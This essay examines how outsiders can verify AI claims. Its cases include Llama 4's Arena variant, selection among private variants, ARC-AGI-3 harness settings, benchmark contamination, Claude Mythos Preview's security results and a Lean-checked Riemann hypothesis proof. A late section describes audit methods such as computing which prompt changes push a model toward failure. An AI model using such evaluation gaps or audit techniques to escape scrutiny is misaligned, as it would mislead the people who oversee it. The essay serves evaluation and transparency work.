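Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, and its announcement gave one of them, Maverick, a rating of 1417 on Chatbot Arena. On this website, a user types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, it should win a share of their contests equal to

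1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points thus means winning about 64 percent of the time. Maverick's 1417 put it in second place.

Meta said in its announcement that the model with that rating was an "experimental chat version", and a note to one of its charts added that this version had been optimised for conversation. The downloadable weights were for a different version of Maverick. When the Arena's operators added that version to the ranking, it came 32nd, more than 100 points lower.

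The operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters, and that Meta's interpretation of their policy did not match what they expected from developers. They changed the policy and published more than 2,000 of the contests. The experimental version wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis, which were easy to tell from the downloadable version's answers without a statistical test.

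Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants, and denied training Llama 4 on test questions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, writes that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results. "Fudged" could describe using a conversational variant for one ranking and another version for other tests, so it isn't evidence that Meta trained on the questions.

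Meta had trained the experimental Maverick to please the kind of people who would judge it, so it did well without the extra computing power that the December o3 needed. Pleasing people in conversation is a real ability that customers might have wanted, but they couldn't download the version that had it.

### The best of 27 variants

Shortly afterwards, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena in the months before Llama 4. The site let developers enter unreleased models under false names, see their ratings and withdraw whatever they did not want to publish. A few large companies used private testing far more than others. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the Arena.

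Even if all 27 variants are equally good, picking the winner raises the score. Each rating comes from a limited number of votes, so it differs from the variant's true level by a random amount, typically about one standard error. Any one variant has a 2.3 percent chance of scoring at least two standard errors too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does is about 46 percent. On average, the best of the 27 scores 2.0 standard errors above the true level, compared with about 1.5 for the best of ten and 2.5 for the best of a hundred.

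The gain from picking the luckiest variant is fairly modest. Between evenly matched models, one rating point changes the expected share of wins by about 0.14 percentage points. With 3,000 votes, that share has a standard error of 0.91 percentage points, or around 6 rating points, so the luckiest of 27 equal variants would gain about 13. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model as an experiment, the ratings came out 17 points apart, with other models in between. Thirteen points can move a model up several places where the ranking is crowded, but they can't explain a fall from second to 32nd, so most of Maverick's advantage must have come from the tuning.

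The operators replied that any developer could test as many variants as it liked, under a policy they had published a year earlier, and that the public ranking listed only models the developers had released. They also objected to simulations that treat the variants as equal, comparing this to assuming that all professional basketball players shoot equally well and that the best shooter is just lucky.

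They have a point. Suppose the variants' true levels have a standard deviation of τ points and the measurement has a standard error of σ. The winner of 27 variants then scores about 2.0 × √(σ² + τ²) above the average variant, and luck accounts for σ² / (σ² + τ²) of that lead. If σ is 6.3 and τ is 20, the winner leads by about 42 points, of which only about 4 are due to luck. In that case, the private testing has mostly served to find a better model.

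Fresh votes collected after the choice also remove the luck from the winner's score, because their errors are independent of the earlier ones. But this works only if the company releases the same version that won the private tests. A company that privately tests 27 versions has more chances to learn what voters like than a company that tests one, and fresh votes don't remove that advantage.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and the test setup

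By 2026 the main argument over ARC-AGI was about the harness, the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3, the third test in the series, consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls and the goal. The score depends on how many moves a model needs compared with a human baseline, not just on how many games it completes. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

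OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the official ARC-AGI-3 test in July 2026. OpenAI's engineers watched it play and found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). It still had a record of its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once that record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too.

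The engineers turned on two features that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while the model wrote about a sixth as much. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

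When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six levels of effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
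| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra at its lowest setting did far better than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The better result was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the 99.9 percent run against $26,000 for the 62.7 percent run. A critic could call o3's best score in December 2024 an expensive demonstration, because it needed 172 times as much computing as its lower score, but that objection doesn't apply to Astra.

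GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and reached 100 percent, but only with the adapter (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). In the Standard harness it scored 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

The 70.3 percent is the better figure for comparing models from different companies, because the Standard harness gives every model the same plain interface. A customer who plans to use Astra through OpenAI's own tools will learn more from the 100 percent, since those tools also retain reasoning and use compaction. Neither figure is a good guide to how Astra performs in another company's software. For judging whether a model could do something dangerous, the highest score under any realistic setup matters most, because someone trying to misuse the model would look for the setup that works.

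The two are easy to mix up because ARC Prize's results page has a single column for ARC-AGI-3. In that column, OpenAI's models go from 7.78 percent in July, using the official harness of the time, to 99.95 percent in September, using the adapter. The Standard figures alone show a smaller but still very large rise, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9 percent in its opening paragraph.

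OpenAI also revised some of the numbers in that announcement after publishing it. A draft for journalists gave the ARC-AGI-3 score at maximum effort, 98.6 percent, while the published version gave 99.99 percent, close to the score at high effort. According to a disclaimer, the scores were the best at any effort, so this was another case of choosing the highest of several results, though it added little more than a point. Forlini found a larger change in the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test, which had gone from 5.5 to 11.5 percent. OpenAI told her the higher figure came from a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy. The company was considering changing it back.

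OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, harness and run. This plausibly explains the small changes, but readers can only allow for such variation if the developer publishes the details. Two Stanford researchers complained to Forlini that OpenAI's technical document didn't even give the number of questions in one of its tests.

### Tests that miss what a model can do

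Low scores can mislead as well as high ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent understated what the model could do. A good score on questions the model has not seen proves that it can do the task with that setup. A poor score is weaker evidence that it can't, because the setup may have kept the model from using an ability it has. o3's timeouts in April 2025 could easily have misled someone in the same way.

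A company has an interest in finding the settings that suit its own model, but OpenAI's explanation deserves credit because it named the two features, and ARC Prize later saw a large gain when it ran a harness with both. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building AI agents, also reports a large gain for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 99.95 percent with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16 percent on the official leaderboard.

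A harness can add to a model's abilities as well as bring out those it already has. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and execute code, and Astra built maze solvers and planners for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. If people write such tools in advance for the games in a test, they deserve part of the credit for the score, just as Chamberlain probably deserves credit for much of Racter's prose. Nobody can divide the credit exactly, but publishing the harness lets outsiders see who contributed what.

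Faulty questions can also make a model look less capable than it is. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. For each one, a model has to repair a fault so that the code passes tests the model can't see. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark no longer measured progress among the best models. Its engineers had examined 138 problems that o3 did not solve reliably, and found serious defects in 59 percent of them. Many of the tests rejected correct repairs, for example by requiring a detail that the problem never mentioned. About 82 problems were defective, or 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that made only correct repairs could have lost up to 16 points.

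### Contamination and private questions

OpenAI's other reason for giving up on SWE-bench Verified was contamination. The problems and their solutions had been on the internet for years, and the leading models that OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of some of them from memory. If a model remembers the answers to a share c of the questions and can solve a share p of the rest, its score is

c + (1 − c) × p

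With p at 60 percent and c at 20 percent, the score is 68 percent. A reader who sees only the score can't tell how much of it comes from p and how much from c.

Defective tests make contamination harder to spot. If a test requires a detail that the problem description doesn't mention, a model that solves the problem independently will fail, but one that memorized the original fix will pass. The benchmark then overrates contaminated models and underrates clean ones.

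Fresh, private questions are the best remedy for memorised answers, because a model can't have memorised what nobody has published. But they stay fresh only for a while, because whenever ARC Prize or Epoch tests a model through an API, the questions reach the developer's computers, and outsiders have to trust the developer not to keep them. For FrontierMath, Epoch planned to give OpenAI the 50 reserved problems without their solutions. A model that had trained on the other solutions should do noticeably worse on those 50. But with so few problems, the standard error for a model that solves a quarter of them is about 6 percentage points, so only a large difference would stand out.

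*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that secrecy also has a drawback, since people who can't see the problems can't tell what a higher score means. If the score rises from 30 to 60 percent, the new model might be much better at mathematics, or the earlier one might have solved only problems that turned out to be unexpectedly simple. The writer could only wait for the release and try a few problems on the new model.

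Better questions would not have prevented the discrepancies over o3 and Llama 4. ARC Prize tested both versions of o3 on the same 100 unpublished puzzles, and the gap in scores came from differences in the model, its training and its computing budget. Chatbot Arena's questions are fresh because users make them up as they go, but its ranking still listed a version of Maverick that nobody could download.

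ARC Prize's annual competition deals with both problems by having entrants submit programs that run offline on private puzzles. The organisers know which version they have tested, and no developer's server receives the questions. In the 2026 results, published on 4 December, the winner solved 91.25 percent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. All the winning programs are open source, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the version that was tested, though not on the private puzzles.

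## Claude Mythos Preview and the Riemann hypothesis proof: what outsiders can check

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but withheld the full model because people might use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published samples instead. The best known was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which OpenAI said took ten tries to generate. Outsiders could download only a small version with about a twelfth of the weights.

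OpenAI released two larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November 2019. After that, anyone with suitable hardware could repeat the company's tests or try the unicorn prompt. This made the claims about GPT-2's ability easy to check, but not the claim that it had been too dangerous to release at once. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the model was fairly harmless or that nine months of warning had helped.

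### Claude Mythos Preview and its first users

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model. Anthropic said the model was so good at computer security that the software industry needed time to prepare, and claimed it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

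Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. At the launch, Anthropic (2026) named eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June, and about 150 more organisations would join. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access.

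These partners could at least run the claimed system, which Racter's readers never could. Some compete with Anthropic and had little reason to flatter it, though Amazon is one of its investors. Their reports are still hard to use as measurements. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that the latest models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but that included OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's.

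Critics complained from the start that outsiders could see too little. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Marcus quotes a sceptic who accepted some of the results but objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model. The sceptic also wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and what people had contributed.

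### What outside evaluators measured

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had access to the model and ran its own tests. Its write-up, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, calls the model "a step up" over earlier ones, reporting further improvement on contained security puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But as the journalist Tom Quinn pointed out, the tests could not show whether the model was a threat to well-defended systems.

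Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most thorough review of the public evidence. Anthropic had claimed a large improvement in two skills, finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. The review assesses these separately because a model can be much better at one than the other.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and drew a trend line through the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Both intervals depend on the same uncertain line, and if that line is too low, both models look too far ahead. The overlap between the intervals therefore doesn't mean that the two models may be equally good.

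Epoch AI analysed the data independently, but much of the measurement was not independent, because the figures came from public leaderboards, AISI's charts and companies' own documents. Four benchmarks account for a lot of the jump, including one of Anthropic's own and AISI's set of simulated networks. On the harder of AISI's two networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. If only one other model had been tested, this would be weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better, since when two equally good models have three successes between them, a given one of them gets all three about one time in ten. Luck is a less likely explanation because all the other models failed.

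Some people who looked at Mythos Preview saw no advance over GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that they were partly talking about another version. Anthropic had an early version and a much stronger one that it gave to partners in April, and some published scores came from the early one. As with o3, one name covered two systems, though this time the weaker version made the claim look exaggerated. Scores on several older benchmarks were also close to the maximum, so those benchmarks could hardly have shown a difference.

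In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz doubts that the model broke a trend after allowing for its greater size and the time that had passed. This is compatible with Epoch AI's finding, because a model can be months ahead of a trend line based on date if its developer made it unusually large. A company or government worried about attacks would have to deal with the same model either way.

The evidence is much less clear for finding flaws. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded flaws of high or critical severity was about 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. The increase coincided with the arrival of Mythos Preview, but also with up to $100 million in credits for using it. Organisations might have found just as many flaws with an older model if they had searched 3.6 times as hard.

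Two pieces of evidence suggest that older models were already good at finding software flaws. The startup AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this may understate the advance. Mythos Preview also reported five flaws in curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software that AI tools had examined before. Only one was real, and it was minor. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier tools. But if those tools had already found nearly all of curl's flaws, even a much better model would have found few.

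A fair comparison would give an old model and a new one the same code and the same budget. Without such a comparison, Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage is probably that it judges the severity of flaws better and raises fewer false alarms. Suppose one in ten of an older tool's reports is real, and half of a newer tool's. To confirm 100 real flaws, people would have to check 1,000 reports from the older tool but only 200 from the newer one. A model could therefore save a lot of work without finding anything its predecessors would have missed.

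### Why Fable 5 was not the same system

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners. According to the unofficial site mythos.one, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 lifts some of the safeguards. This made the April claims hard for the public to check, because the new models were successors to Mythos Preview and the public one switched to an older model on the questions that the claims were about.

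On one security benchmark, Anthropic reported scores of 36.7 percent for Mythos 5, 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 percent for Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 underneath, and its safeguard diverts half of the tasks to Opus 4.8, it would score about 26.7 percent. A tester might then conclude that the underlying model was weaker than Mythos Preview, even though it scores higher on this benchmark without the safeguard.

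The effect would be even larger on long tasks. If a task takes 20 sensitive requests and the safeguard catches each with a probability of 10 percent, only 12 percent of attempts would stay with the stronger model throughout.

Anthropic announced the switch and had a plausible safety reason for it, whereas some of the resellers described earlier substituted models secretly to save money. Testers therefore know they have a different system, but knowing this doesn't let them test the original. A public test of Fable 5 is a good measure of what a stranger can get out of it, which is more useful to someone worried about misuse by the general public.

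### What the Lean check establishes

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Anyone with enough computing power could check the whole proof, whereas outsiders could check only part of Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview.

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

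ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and ask where it equals zero. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½. This limits how irregularly the primes can be spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula estimates their number to within 1.1 million.

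Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean rather than an ordinary paper. Lean is a language in which people or programs write proofs so precisely that a computer can check each step. A fairly small program, the kernel, checks whether every step follows from earlier ones by the permitted rules. The check doesn't depend on where a step came from. In the same way, somebody who hears that 8,051 is 83 × 97 can check it by multiplying the two numbers, whether the other person calculated them, guessed them or found them in a book.

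A file that passes can still mislead. It might prove a different theorem, for instance by redefining the zeta function as something simpler, or it might slip the conclusion in as an assumption. Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask of any such file, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day:

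- The formal statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file of raw proof steps.
- The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate copy of the statement that used only Mathlib's definitions.
- The steps are valid. Several checkers written by different people accepted them. Two of the checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false result, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

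Other checks were for hidden assumptions. Sutherland found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and that the copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, got the same result for the axioms and also ran an independent kernel on the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems rely on (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

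Both men used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to check a proof by Anthropic's mathematician. The kernels gave the verdict rather than Claude, which makes this connection less worrying, and Rubinstein published his scripts so that others could repeat the work. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs at once.

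The check therefore establishes that the theorem is true without anyone having to know how Claude works or trust Anthropic's account of it. It also avoids problems that make other results hard to interpret. Contamination doesn't matter, because a memorised proof would still be valid, and in this case nobody had a finished one to memorise. The number of failed attempts doesn't matter either, because a valid proof is valid however many invalid ones it was picked from.

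The proof shows that Alpöge and Claude, working together, could solve this problem at least once. That is a very strong result, since Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 as the date for a proof with AI's help. But the Lean files don't show how often the pair would succeed on problems of similar difficulty, or how much computing the proof took.

The check also leaves people without an explanation. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It passed the same kinds of check but is still hard to read. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long, and it takes the thirteen statements at its centre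 from the Lean proof or leaves their proofs for later.

Two days before the announcement, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton argued that checking by machine is no substitute for human understanding, a view they have defended since 1979. This time they were criticizing a mass release of proofs by OpenAI. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they name three weaknesses of automated proofs: specification (stating the right theorem), regress (checking the checker) and utility. For the Riemann hypothesis, the four criteria deal with the first two about as well as anyone could ask. Utility is the better objection, because mathematicians wanted a proof largely for the new ideas it would bring, and they have only begun to extract them.

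A Lean proof doesn't show that the explanation published with it is correct. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations did not correspond to the written one. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing only Lean, so people could trust the proof before they could read it. On the same day, another mathematician posted a 940-page proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. People could read this one but couldn't yet trust it, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

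### Who did what in the Riemann proof

Outsiders can't tell from the Lean files how much of them Claude wrote and how much Alpöge did. The main source on the division of work is Alpöge's own announcement, a statement followed by a timeline.

In the statement, Alpöge says that he had the idea of combining two approaches that already worked together in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to a similar situation for the real problem. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his description of what came next, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." In one example he gives, the argument repeats a certain construction many times, and Claude suggested the number of repetitions, which was √X for a weighted count of the primes up to X. Alpöge writes that there were tens of such moments. He also admits that he has little mastery of some of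 the mathematics in the proof, which fits his account, since he could hardly have supplied those parts himself.

The timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. Its first entry is a method that Mowshowitz credits to an OpenAI announcement, so the work apparently also drew on a rival company's results. Claude compiled the timeline after searching the records of the work, and Alpöge warns that his descriptions of the parts he understands least may make no sense. The timeline is useful as a list of dates, but it is less reliable as evidence of who contributed what, because it comes from the two parties whose contributions are in question.

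Alpöge has reasons both to play down Claude's role and to play it up, though neither affects whether the theorem is true. Praising Claude means giving up some personal credit for the most famous result in mathematics, which makes his praise more believable. But he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude and had gone public the day before, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). He says the timing was unrelated.

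Other commentators have mostly stressed the human contribution. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, writes that Alpöge guided Claude extensively over months and that current AI could not have produced the proof alone. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also says the proof seems to have needed its expert guide, unlike other recent results by AI. The dated steps cover only six weeks, so "months" must include earlier work.

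Marcus's first point is well supported, because Alpöge describes the guidance himself. The second goes further than the evidence, because Claude may not have needed all the help it had. To find out, somebody would have to give the same model the problem with no hints, then with the simplified setting, then with more of Alpöge's suggestions, and see where it began to succeed. This is becoming harder to do properly because the proof is now public and models trained from now on may have seen it. The test would need an older model without internet access.

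The conversations between Alpöge and Claude would be much better evidence than the announcement. They would show who first proposed each idea, how many of Claude's suggestions failed and which ones Alpöge rejected. He released the Lean files but not the conversations. Even complete logs would not include what he worked out on paper or learned from colleagues.

Bylines don't help outsiders much, because they follow company policy, and two papers produced in the same way could have different ones. OpenAI now signs its mathematical papers only with the company's name, Anthropic lists Claude as author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. David Holmes, a mathematician at Leiden, told Quanta Magazine that authorship used to combine several things, including having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for it and answering questions about it. Hexagon, a new server for mathematical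 papers, separates some of these. It requires a person to take responsibility, and contributors are asked how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand. Such answers are still self-reported, but outsiders would learn far more about the Riemann proof from them than from a byline.

### What developers have to disclose

Few language model outputs come with a certificate like a Lean proof. To judge the rest, outsiders depend on what developers publish.

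The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46 and OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The researchers had changed the indicators and the list of companies, so the fall doesn't measure exactly how much more secretive companies had become. A high score also doesn't mean that a company's disclosures are true or that its model is good.

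The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure, though most of it is not to the public. Since August 2025, companies that put general-purpose models on the European market have had to document matters such as design, training methods and computing power, and the EU's AI Office can ask for this documentation. Companies that build on a model get less information, and the public gets a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and demand access to it, including the source code. Its powers to enforce these rules began in August 2026.

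California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, emphasises publication more. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and explains how far outside evaluators were involved. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. They must also send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, including some that the public can't try.

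Neither law would have entitled an independent researcher to run Mythos Preview. SB 53 requires a developer to say whether outsiders tested a model, but not to invite any. In Europe, the right of access belongs to the Commission and the experts it appoints. AISI tested Mythos Preview because Anthropic let it, and evaluators who need a company's permission may hesitate to annoy that company.

### Why auditors ask for more than answers

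Even evaluators who have access often see only a model's answers. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a rigorous audit needs more than this. Part of the problem is that nobody can try every possible prompt. If a dangerous failure happens once in 10,000 requests, a tester who sends 1,000 will miss it about 90 percent of the time. A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 requests can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a popular service could fail thousands of times a day.

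An auditor who has the weights can use software to calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a failure, instead of trying prompts at random. The auditor can also look for signs of dangerous knowledge inside the model, or train it a little further to see whether a hidden ability comes back. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. With such records, an auditor of Mythos Preview could answer the sceptic's questions about conditions and human help, which prompting alone can't answer.

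Researchers still can't read most of what a model does from its weights, so an audit that finds nothing alarming inside the model doesn't prove that it is safe. But auditors with the weights can do everything that auditors without them can, and more.

Developers withhold details for several reasons. Competitors could copy expensive training methods, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Publishing test questions makes them unreliable for testing later models. Disclosing details of the training data can lead to lawsuits over copyright and privacy, which explains the secrecy but does little to justify it. With Mythos Preview, a full description of an unrepaired flaw would also help attackers.

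The last reason is strong, but it applies to each flaw only until people have had time to install the repair. In the meantime, a developer can publish a hash of its report on the flaw. When it publishes the report itself after the repair, anyone can confirm that the report existed on the earlier date. Without describing any flaw, a company can also disclose most of what would help outsiders judge the claim, including how many attempts a model made, how much they cost, how many of its reports were false and what the company's own staff contributed.

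The danger of theft is a reason to control access to the weights, and Casper and colleagues suggest ways to do that. Auditors could work on the developer's premises under the kind of contract that financial auditors sign, or run approved tests through a connection that doesn't let them copy the weights. These arrangements would protect most trade secrets, but the public would have to trust the auditors. By contrast, anyone who doubted the first people to check the Riemann proof could download the files and run another kernel.
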